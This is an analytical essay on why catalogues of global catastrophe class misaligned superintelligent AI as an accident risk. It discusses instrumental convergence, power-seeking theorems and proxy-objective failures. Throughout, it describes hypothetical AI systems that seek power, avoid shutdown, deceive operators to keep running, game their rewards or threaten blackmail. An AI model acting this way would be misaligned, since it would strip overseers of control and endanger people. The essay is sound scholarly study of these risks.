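# Misaligned superintelligent AI as an accident risk in catalogues of global catastrophe

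## How catalogues of global catastrophe sort their risks

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process, such as a pandemic, nuclear war or asteroid impact, that could seriously harm human well-being across the world. Since the early 2000s researchers have compiled many catalogues of these risks, partly so that people can compare threats that specialists otherwise study one at a time. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular entry. Some influential catalogues list it among the accidents, where it refers to a very capable machine whose makers gave it the wrong goals without meaning any harm. AI that people use as a weapon tends to appear near terrorism and war, if it is listed at all.

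Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays by specialists, define a global catastrophe only loosely. They exclude a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, include one that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion, and decline to set a threshold between those figures. The most severe kind of global catastrophic risk is an existential risk, which threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed some 20 to 50 million people, perhaps more, so it was clearly a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered. Humanity would not recover from an existential catastrophe, and so could not learn from the first one how to prevent others.

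Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AI (some writers prefer "non-aligned") pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, or that conflict with human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example in *Existential Risks* (2002). People ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the entire solar system into one enormous computer to do so, killing the person who posed the problem. The machine is working on exactly the problem people gave it, so it has not broken down in the ordinary sense, and the story does not require malice. Bostrom attributes the disaster to the builders, who mistakenly made a subgoal the machine's top goal.

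The definition of misalignment has two halves because builders can get a goal wrong in two ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the AI chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, called them technical and philosophical failure. In a technical failure, the builders choose a decent goal but specify or implement it badly, so the machine ends up with a different one. In a philosophical failure, the machine gets the goal its builders chose, but they chose badly. This still counts as an accident because catalogues of disasters classify results, and nobody intended the result.

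### Why origin matters

Catalogues of global catastrophe can sort risks in many ways. *What could go wrong?*, an online review of catastrophe lists, describes one list that sorts 153 possible crises by field, from political to environmental, and another that sorts by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads around the world and at what level prevention breaks down. A catalogue can also sort risks by origin, separating natural disasters from those that people cause by accident and those they cause deliberately.

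Sorting risks by how they start is useful because the start of a disaster is often the best place to stop it, and different starts need different measures. Nobody can keep a supervolcano from erupting, so Bostrom and Cirkovic turn to limiting the damage. They point out that a larger food reserve than the two months of grain the world then held would help people through the failed harvests. Preventing accidents is more a matter of careful engineering. One old worry about nanotechnology is that microscopic machines could copy themselves and consume the living world. Bostrom mentions that engineers could make the machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but someone who wants the machines to spread will leave them out. Keeping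 the technology out of the wrong hands might help against deliberate misuse, as might having a defence ready that can cope with a designer who is trying to beat it.

Classifying a catastrophe as an accident or an attack helps more with preventing it than with responding to it. Suppose that a dangerous virus kills millions of people. It might have escaped from a laboratory where researchers had altered it to understand pandemics better, or a cult might have made the same virus and released it. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, describes both possibilities, and for the deliberate one cites the Rajneeshee cult's attack in 1984 and the Aum Shinrikyo sect's attacks in the early 1990s. Tighter laboratory containment, or a halt to the riskiest experiments, might have prevented the escape but would have done little about a cult with its own laboratory. Police work and checks on who buys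 the equipment might have stopped the cult, but not the well-meaning researchers. Once the virus is spreading, its origin matters much less, because doctors need the same vaccines and surveillance in either case.

An accident can also make deliberate misuse easier. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus posed no risk to humans, but the work soon appeared in the open scientific literature, and Bostrom worried that someone could use it to modify smallpox in the same way.

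### Error and terror

The best-known names for accidental and deliberate catastrophe, "error" and "terror", come from the British cosmologist Martin Rees. Rees (2003) used them in *Our final hour* (published in Britain as *Our Final Century*), in a chapter titled "Post-2000 threats: terror and error". He applied both words to catastrophes caused by individuals and small groups, who, in his view, were gaining the power to do damage that only states could once do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, in *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2020), says the book argues convincingly that people should fear error no less than terror, and that researchers are often too relaxed about the dangers of their own work.

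According to The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Rees bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. The bet covered both error and terror but excluded natural outbreaks. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. When Covid-19 arrived, the number of deaths proved easier to establish than the origin. In *All We Have Is Each Other*, written in April 2020 when the count stood above 211,000, Ostertag was already asking whether the pandemic was a case of "bioerror" or the result of ever closer contact between people and other species. After the deadline had passed, Rees and Pinker took up the question of who had won in *Wagering on catastrophe*. Sorting catastrophes by origin depends on knowing the origin, which can remain unknown even when everybody agrees about the harm.

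Rees used the pair "error or terror" mostly for biology, with some attention to computer attacks. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, he asks whether society can protect itself against either from people with biological and cyber expertise. He brings up superintelligent machines only afterwards, among the prospects for later decades. Other writers applied the pair to AI. Jones puts a badly programmed superintelligence under error, beside laboratory leaks and runaway nanomachines. She also thinks the pair is too narrow, because it directs attention to blundering or malicious individuals and away from the institutions and incentives around them. Her main example is climate change, which has no single culprit of either sort.

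### Where the catalogues put AI

Bostrom distinguished accidents from deliberate acts a year before Rees's book, but he divides his list mainly by outcome, into four classes. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never develops beyond its present form. In a shriek, humanity does develop further, but the future that results is a very narrow slice of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things that people value. Bostrom's definition of a bang mentions both accidents and deliberate acts of destruction, and the bangs include a separate nanotechnology entry for each.

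Bostrom ordered the eleven entries under "bangs" roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first and accidental misuse sixth, because he thought responsible engineering could make the accident very improbable. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth. In that entry, which is only a few lines long, he writes that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. He illustrates this with the story of the mathematical problem.

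Bostrom's list has no companion entry for a superintelligence that somebody deliberately turns against humanity. The nearest equivalent is in another class, the "shrieks", under a repressive totalitarian global regime. There Bostrom imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, so that the whole future reflects the group's peculiar values. Although the group uses AI deliberately, he treats this as a political danger and gives "Flawed superintelligence" its own entry just above. This early and influential list therefore included the idea of misaligned AI as a mistake. But Bostrom was describing how such a disaster might happen, not arguing that "accident" is the right word for it, and he had limited confidence in the distinction between accident and intention. For example, states deliberately build nuclear arsenals and keep them on hair-trigger alert,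 yet the war that follows may be one that nobody wanted.

Six years later, Bostrom and Cirkovic organized their book by the origin of the risks. After some background chapters, it covers risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. AI is in the part on unintended consequences, with climate change, pandemics, particle physics experiments and social collapse. The part on hostile acts covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government, but has no chapter on AI weapons.

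The placement of the AI chapter is decent evidence that the editors saw the main danger as something going wrong rather than an enemy attack, but it is not evidence that they had weighed AI weapons and found them minor. Each technology gets one chapter, so nanotechnology, which Bostrom had earlier split in two, had to go on one side, and the editors put it with hostile acts. They warn that the division is "for convenience only" and that the placement of a risk is often fairly arbitrary. They put pandemics under unintended consequences, even though most germs arise in nature, because human trade and travel spread them. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, called the categories fuzzy but helpful, which seems about right.

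A catalogue that explicitly lists non-aligned superintelligent AI under accidents and weaponised AI under deliberate harm is harder to find than one might expect, though several do half of this. Jones puts badly programmed superintelligence under error, but mentions malicious use of AI only as a subject that later researchers took up. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* has a section on "failures of non-aligned AI" alongside sections on narrow AI and on wars between AIs, but no accident heading. Among the lists that *What could go wrong?* collects, one from 2018 includes "weaponized artificial intelligence" and one from 2024 includes uncontrolled AI and the militarisation of space, but neither sorts by intent. Eisenpress (2024), in the Future of Life Institute page *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, puts biological weapons made with AI's help under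 "risks from bad actors". IEA's *Apocalypse Next* (2024) has a heading for human ill-will, but puts new technologies under a separate heading that covers both misuse and unwanted consequences.

The closest match to a catalogue that lists misaligned superintelligent AI as an accident risk is *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, a document from 2019 or later by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It separates "accident risks", with takeover by "a power-seeking, misaligned AI" as the example, from "misuse risks", such as people using an aligned AI to wage an extinction-scale war. However, the document covers only AI, not global catastrophe in general, and because its subject is misuse, it mentions accident risk mainly to set it aside.

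### Three questions about an AI catastrophe

"Power-seeking" is an odd word for an accident, because ordinary accidents, such as a boiler bursting, don't involve seeking anything. This suggests that "accident" is being used in several senses at once, which three questions can separate: whether any person intended the harm, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether the AI system itself aims at it.

The catalogues sort risks by intent. A laboratory escape and a misaligned superintelligence count as accidents, while a cult's attack and a war count as deliberate harm. This distinction also shows why alignment does not protect against misuse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, the AI is aligned, and the harm comes from what people do with it.

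People can foresee harm without intending it and go ahead anyway, and some classifications account for this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions an earlier scheme that sorts AI risks by accountability and separates "willful indifference" from weaponisation by criminals or states. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, on Jones's account, distinguish damage that people cause unknowingly from damage they cause knowingly. Whether harm from a superintelligence would count as foreseen depends on how much detail foresight requires. Bostrom described the general kind of disaster in 2002, so a developer today could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. It is much less clear whether anyone could foresee that a particular machine would behave that way.

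The question of what the system itself aims at does not arise for a virus or a volcano. A system can aim at something without feelings or spite. Yudkowsky, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, treats a superintelligence as a very powerful optimisation process, a system that reliably brings about a few specific outcomes out of an enormous number of possible ones. In that sense, the machine in Bostrom's story aims at the answer to a mathematical problem, and the death of the person who asked is a side effect. If the machine instead killed people because they might switch it off before it finished, it would be aiming at their deaths as a means. The builders may have made the same mistake in both versions, and none of them wanted anyone to die in either.

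## The case for calling it an accident

Almost nobody wants a superintelligence to wipe out humanity or take permanent power over it. If one did so anyway, the likely cause would be that its goal differed from the one people meant to give it, either because they specified the goal badly or because the system learned a different one. Engineers use the word "accident" for unintended harm from something people built. A catastrophe of this kind would therefore be an accident, regardless of its scale or how much its builders were to blame.

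The claim that almost nobody wants the outcome is hard to dispute. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), objects mainly to dividing AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse, as though there were no other kinds. He also thinks that "accident" excuses negligence, but he agrees that practically nobody wants to destroy the world. But if somebody built an AI to kill everyone and it succeeded, that would be mass murder, and the argument gives no reason to call it anything else.

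Most of the dispute is about what engineers mean by "accident". In the discussion that followed Krueger's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cited the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. President Carter's commission on it had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame, and Byrnes doubts that anyone read the title as a claim that nobody was at fault. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made the same point about the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. He thinks that when a company releases a product, calling its failure an accident if anything makes people ask why nobody dealt with the problem. Another participant, quoting from memory, said that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines an accident as, roughly, an unplanned and undesired loss, which would include losses of any size, whether or not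 someone was to blame.

The term works less well in ordinary English, where many people take "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame. For that reason, some people in road safety now avoid the word, and some car insurers prefer "collision". Rob Bensinger, who defended the term in the same discussion, thought the worse problem was that it sounds minor, since it can describe breaking a plate as well as destroying a universe. "Catastrophic accident" helps convey the scale but can still suggest that nobody was to blame. The engineering sense is well enough established to support the classification, but a writer who relies on it can't assume that the public will understand it that way.

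Describing misaligned AI in engineering's terms also doesn't make engineering's methods applicable to it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), software safety engineering relies on people having explicitly programmed the structure that controls a system. A modern AI system learns that structure in training and stores it in numbers that people cannot readily interpret, so engineers can't find the faulty line by reading the program.

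### How the word came into use

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the word "accident" in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's science fiction story *True Names*. Minsky expected people to stop writing detailed programs and simply tell computers what they wanted. He thought this was dangerous because the more freedom we give our servants to choose their methods, the more "we expose ourselves to possible accidents". We might discover too late that they had misread our goals, as in the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs that make themselves more and more powerful, because it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their goals ahead of ours. The phrase also appears in a considerably revised web version, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*.

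In that phrase, humans have the accident while designing the machine. What the machine does afterwards can be entirely purposeful, which makes it much less odd to call takeover by a "power-seeking" AI an accident. Minsky even allowed that the servants might misinterpret our goals maliciously.

The villain of Vinge's story fits this description well. The Mailman is a security program that a team at the US National Security Agency wrote roughly ten years earlier to grow inside large computer systems. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody seems to have left a copy running. One character explains that the program was only doing its job of protecting the system from everyone, including its owners.

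The phrase "AI accident" seems to have come later. In 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a plan for a centre to study risks of human extinction, and quoted the philosopher Huw Price, one of its founders, about his co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer. Price said that in his pessimistic moments Tallinn felt more likely to die from "an AI accident" than from cancer or heart disease. Price told the story slightly differently in an article for the centre, CSER. In that version the two men are sharing a taxi in Copenhagen, and Tallinn puts the chance only as high as that of dying from cancer or heart disease. This secondhand remark is thin evidence about terminology, but it does show that by 2012 someone could use "accident" for a possible AI disaster on this scale without explaining it.

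"Accident" became a formal category when a funder had to decide what to fund. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, began looking into advanced AI in the mid-2010s. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) divides the dangers into "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". Its examples of misuse are the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. Its example of an accident is someone creating an extremely powerful AI agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests. This is nearly the same as the distinction between weaponised and misaligned AI. GiveWell also observed that the organisations most active in the field had concentrated on loss of control, although weapons and social control seemed potentially just as important.

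The following year Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out Open Philanthropy's reasons for making AI a priority. He kept "misuse risks" and "accident risks" and added "other risks", which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse. His example was automation that worsens inequality, and he thought this group less likely to cause a global catastrophe. Accidents could cause one, he argued, because as AI systems become more capable, they will pursue the goals people assign them more effectively and less predictably. Harm could then come from a mismatch between what programmers mean and what they formally specify, from a system's failure to detect that its circumstances have changed, or from some other technical problem.

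Karnofsky's impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions, but that the stakes made the risk worth working on. He also warned that institutions might skimp on those precautions if they were racing to deploy powerful systems. The accident category therefore included competition from early on as something that makes accidents more likely.

A few weeks later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident in technical terms as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design a real AI system poorly. Their running example is an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. They note that the same issue arises in almost any engineering discipline, and expect it to matter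 more as AI systems become more autonomous. A system that only makes recommendations can do only limited harm, whereas one that runs an industrial process can do harm that people may not be able to correct.

Amodei and colleagues count badly specified goals in superintelligent agents among the accidents that the public was already discussing, but they set such extreme scenarios aside because they think these lead to speculative and imprecise debate. They therefore class misaligned superintelligence as an accident without arguing for that classification.

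*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident in two slightly different ways. It first refers to "unintended" harm, then describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and "unexpected" results. These definitions differ because people often expect results they don't intend, such as a hangover after drinking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the original problems with real cases, quotes the version with "unexpected". Under that version, a disaster would not be an accident if the developer had read the warnings and seen it coming, so the case for the accident label depends on the version with "unintended".

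The vocabulary spread from a small circle of people who talked to one another, so the funder's and the researchers' use of the word is not independent evidence that it is useful. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a short post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had already advised on the 2015 overview.

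### What the word is good for

In 2017, Lee Sharkey argued that people worried about superintelligence, who often wrote simply of "AI risk", should say "AI accidents" more often. "AI risk" was so vague that newcomers tended to interpret it through films they remembered. "Accident" makes clear that nobody intends harm. The danger is that someone will switch on an extremely capable machine with a badly designed objective.

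Byrnes has met the misunderstanding that Sharkey wanted to prevent. He distinguishes an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He complains that people new to the subject assume he must mean the second, even after he has told them some 25 times that he doesn't. That is one person's experience, and one of Sharkey's readers sensibly suggested testing the wording in a survey of AI researchers. But the misunderstanding is easy to make, and "accident" does correct it. However, the word rules out malice only by humans. A system that deceives its operators to keep running behaves like an adversary, whatever its builders intended.

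Sharkey also argued that the word "accident" puts small and large failures on one scale. The examples ranged from self-driving cars that crash because of a software fault, to a household robot that hears "Cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat, to a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. Sharkey set no upper limit on the size of an accident. Sceptics and worriers could then agree that accidents happen and that somebody should prevent them, and disagree only about how large they could get. Engineers already talk about preventing car accidents and bridge collapses rather than "car risk" or "bridge risk". Sharkey also hoped that officials who would be embarrassed to bring up superintelligence in a meeting would find it easier to discuss accidents of every size.

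This is partly an argument about persuasion, and some readers distrusted it for that reason. One pointed out that AI researchers might agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of self-driving cars, then find that they had apparently endorsed a theory about superintelligence. Another feared that money meant for the largest dangers would go to stopping robots from bumping into things. The reply was that research on the largest dangers was already unpopular and would probably get even less money if it had to compete as a separate field.

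Putting small and large AI accidents on a single scale is reasonable when comparing their causes but less so when comparing their remedies. The robot that cooks the cat and the machine that makes paperclips both go wrong because they pursue an instruction that leaves out most of what people care about. When a household robot does something dreadful, its owner switches it off, the manufacturer investigates, and the next model is better. Learning to manage such accidents will not necessarily prepare people for the largest ones, in which the system may be able to prevent anyone from switching it off and there may be nobody left to build the next model.

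### Doing harm by working well

A more searching objection raised in response to Sharkey was that an accident is a one-time departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would do harm by behaving normally. The objector believed that every specification of behaviour then known would lead to disaster if a sufficiently advanced AI followed it thoroughly. If so, fixing bugs would not prevent the catastrophe.

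The description of the danger is accurate. GiveWell made the same point in 2015, when it wrote that the worry is that a very intelligent machine would intensely pursue the precise, flawed goal people had programmed into it, not that it would misunderstand what they want. But that doesn't make "accident" the wrong word, because engineers don't use it only for departures from a machine's normal operation. If a bridge falls down because its designer miscalculated the load, the design has failed, even though every bolt may have performed exactly to specification.

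Amodei and colleagues clearly had such failures in mind. They include cases in which the designer chose the wrong objective and the system does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over. It would do the same again, and so would every other robot with that objective. The harm comes from poor design rather than a malfunction, and it meets their definition of an accident because it departs from what the designer wanted.

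This reply does not fully answer the objection. If the objector is right that all known specifications lead to disaster, then a well-informed person should expect disaster from building such a machine. In Byrnes's example, someone drives with his eyes closed for 20 seconds on a dare from his friends and goes through the front door of a shop. It is natural to say that he drove into the shop accidentally, even though the crash was highly predictable. But people would hardly say that his plan carried an "accident risk", because that phrase suggests a mostly safe activity with an occasional failure. Whether building superintelligence is like that is one of the main points of disagreement, and the name of the category should not presuppose an answer.

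### Hard cases

Suppose a would-be dictator builds a superintelligence to seize power, but the AI is misaligned, escapes the dictator's control and kills everyone. Bensinger counts this as an accident. In his view, it doesn't matter what people wanted to do with an AI if they are completely unable to get it to do that, and the disaster would unfold much like any other AI accident.

Calling the extinction an accident seems right, because the dictator intended only oppression. A terrorist whose bomb goes off in his workshop and brings down the apartment block has also had an accident. Bensinger's argument for this classification is less satisfactory, because it covers only what happens after the AI escapes control. Separating accidents from attacks is useful mainly for prevention, and keeping the technology away from the dictator, which is a measure against misuse, would have prevented this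 extinction. Better alignment would have prevented it too, but on its own would have given the dictator a reliable tool for oppression.

Byrnes describes a war between two countries in which the generals on each side want their AI to help them win, even if it kills enemy citizens and bystanders. Both AIs do as they are told, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes thinks this is neither an accident, because each AI did what its makers wanted, nor misuse, because neither country need be a "bad actor" in the usual sense. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, meaning that people want certain things but haven't settled what they want in every situation that might follow.

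Byrnes asks whether the AI behaved as its makers wished, while Krueger asks whether they wished for the result. With a misaligned superintelligence the answer to both is no, so the difference is easy to overlook. In the war, the behaviour was intended but the total result was not. The definition from Amodei and colleagues concerns unintended behaviour, which favours Byrnes. The catalogues of global catastrophe classify results, but they offer little help with wars. Bostrom noticed that a nuclear war may be one nobody wanted, yet he and Cirkovic still listed nuclear war among the hostile acts.

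Byrnes's argument is stronger, at least if the categories are supposed to guide prevention. An agreement between the two countries might have saved lives, but making either AI more faithful to its makers' wishes would not have. That makes the war look more like a structural risk, one that comes mainly from incentives and competition. Byrnes calls his line between intended and unintended behaviour "pretty solid" but not "rock solid". He regards the unclear cases as marginal, and puts a power-seeking AI that kills everyone firmly on the unintended side.

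### The class in official use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the most official survey of the subject, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These groups closely resemble the ones Karnofsky used ten years earlier, and the last again covers harm from widespread use.

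Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under malfunctions. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The same category includes unreliability, such as AI systems inventing information or writing faulty code. It therefore covers everything from a chatbot's made-up reference to the possible extinction of humanity, much as Sharkey recommended.

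Bengio and colleagues justify their three categories only as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm, and say they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They do not say why they treat loss of control as a malfunction, but their account of how it might happen suggests a reason. They accept that a person could deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, whether out of malice, because they believe humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to an AI system and want to free it from restrictions. But they describe misalignment as "a more common concern". They therefore seem to classify loss of control by its most discussed cause, which is a reasonable way to organise a long document but not an argument that losing control of AI must be an accident.

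"Malfunction" is also less suitable than "accident" because it implies that something has broken, and so is open to the objection about systems that do harm by working well. Bengio and colleagues define the category more broadly than its name suggests, to include systems that "behave in unexpected and harmful ways". They judge misalignment by what people intended. For example, they call an early version of a leading chatbot misaligned because it threatened to blackmail and expose a user, and nobody had intended it to produce such messages.

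Bengio and colleagues limit the section on malfunctions to what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. People can also lose control passively, by relying on AI for more and more important decisions. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios under risks to human autonomy, which they class as systemic. Deliberately setting an AI free would fit their description of malicious use. Loss of control could therefore fall under any of the three categories, and it is clearly an accident only when a misaligned system escapes against its makers' wishes.

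## How a system nobody meant to be harmful could cause a catastrophe

The standard argument that a misaligned system could escape its makers' control and cause a catastrophe has four premises. First, a system's intelligence does not determine its aims. Second, many different aims give a capable system some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Third, training can give a system an aim that nobody chose. Fourth, a superintelligence could act on that aim before people managed to correct it. None of these premises requires anyone to want the harm, so if the argument is sound, the catastrophe could happen by accident. If the argument is unsound, "accident" would still be the right word for such a catastrophe, but it would be unlikely to happen.

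### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If this is right, we can't count on the common assumption that a really intelligent machine would notice that wiping out humanity is wrong, and so wouldn't do it. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles and agents able to sit anywhere on the graph. Chess programs, for example, range from feeble to far better than any human, but all have the same goal. Bostrom's own examples are machines that count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible.

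The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend it as a claim about possibility and then use it as though hostile AI were likely. This is a fair criticism of some versions of the argument, because the possibility of a clever machine that wants only paperclips doesn't show that anybody will build one. The thesis removes one reason to assume that advanced AI would be safe, but any reason for alarm has to come from elsewhere, mostly from how developers train AI systems.

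Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need a greater degree of the general intelligence that people have. But the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as skill at finding means to a given end. A generally intelligent being can also ask whether its ends are worth pursuing, just as a person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. For the standard argument to work, this machine must be able to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but unable to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary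 to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

One reply is that the machine could understand that people consider other things more important than Go and still go on playing. Müller and Cannon consider a version of this reply, in which a machine has moral insight but no moral motivation, and think it needs more defence than anyone has given it. They point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. But humans usually revise one goal in the light of others they already have. Bostrom noted that a member of a social species may care about loyalty or its reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about either. Such a mind might have no other goals that would lead it to revise the one it has.

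Reflection might not offer much protection. Müller and Cannon don't advocate the view that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, but they think there are some arguments for it and that a superintelligent being might accept them. They also concede that a highly capable machine with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, though they deny that this would involve superintelligence. Damage caused by bad design would still be an accident, and perhaps a catastrophic one.

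### Why many goals make power useful

The second premise, usually called instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals call for some of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008. In his 2014 example, which Müller and Cannon retell, a computer has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. It works out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help, and that it has to survive in order to play, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It may eventually conclude that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or to kill everyone. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

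Critics have replied that such stories attribute human urges to machines. In response, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that does not assume such urges. They model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and in which each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could collect from a given state onwards, averaged over many reward functions.

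The result rests on symmetry, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of four states. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will head for the state with the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 arrangements, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other 18.

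Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any reward function, they consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. At least as many of these arrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer, provided the larger set of options contains a matching copy of the smaller one. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

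An agent that keeps its options open isn't necessarily dangerous. By the same reasoning, Turner and colleagues expect a robot crossing a room to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking power means taking it from others. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite models where the agent can observe the whole state, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold for real systems too, but have not proved it.

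A larger difficulty is that counting reward functions doesn't establish how probable each one is. Developers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random, and could in principle choose one under which a system accepts shutdown. Turner and colleagues recognise this, and answer that such reward functions may be hard to specify. The theorem therefore describes what to expect when nothing is known about a system's goal. How far it applies to a real system depends on how well developers control the goal the system ends up with.

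Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a reason to seek power will usually be strong enough to act on. Taking over the universe would probably help her find good romance, for example, but it is so difficult that the idea is laughable. It might be easier for AI systems, but she thinks it is an open empirical question whether it would be easy enough to be their best plan. The goal also has to concern the distant future, because a machine that cares only about winning its current timed chess game has no time to accumulate resources. This is consistent with the theorem, whose shutdown results apply to agents that weigh the distant future as heavily as the present.

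Grace also questions whether advanced AI will pursue any goal so thoroughly. She imagines a household robot made up of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so. Customers might prefer it, because a machine that zealously pursues a badly stated goal is not much use to them. One of her readers replied that competition will favour more thorough pursuit of goals, since a system told to accumulate money will make more of it than one told to behave like a human investor. Developers have since put great effort into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which suggests that the reader was at least partly right. But even a very capable agent of this kind need not pursue its goal to the extreme.

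### When the measure leaves something out

Developers usually can't state everything they want, so they train a system on a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. Suppose people care about two things, x and y, and have 100 units of resources to split between them. The value they get is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then ever more slowly, so the first few units of each matter much more than later ones. But only x is easy to measure, so the developers tell the system to maximise x alone, starting from x = 30.

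| x (what the system maximises) | y (what it ignores) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

At first the system does what its developers hoped. As x rises from 30 to 50, true value rises to its maximum of 7.82. After that, each extra unit of x lowers true value, though a chart of the proxy would still show steady improvement. At 90, one more unit adds about 0.01 through x and takes away about 0.11 through y. True value reaches about zero when x is 99.99, and falls without limit as y approaches zero.

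Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a similar result for any number of things that people care about. In their model, a robot's objective mentions only some of these things, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This is a disaster if, by people's own values, gains in some things cannot keep making up for losses in others. Any incomplete objective then eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off, provided the things it omits can fall far enough.

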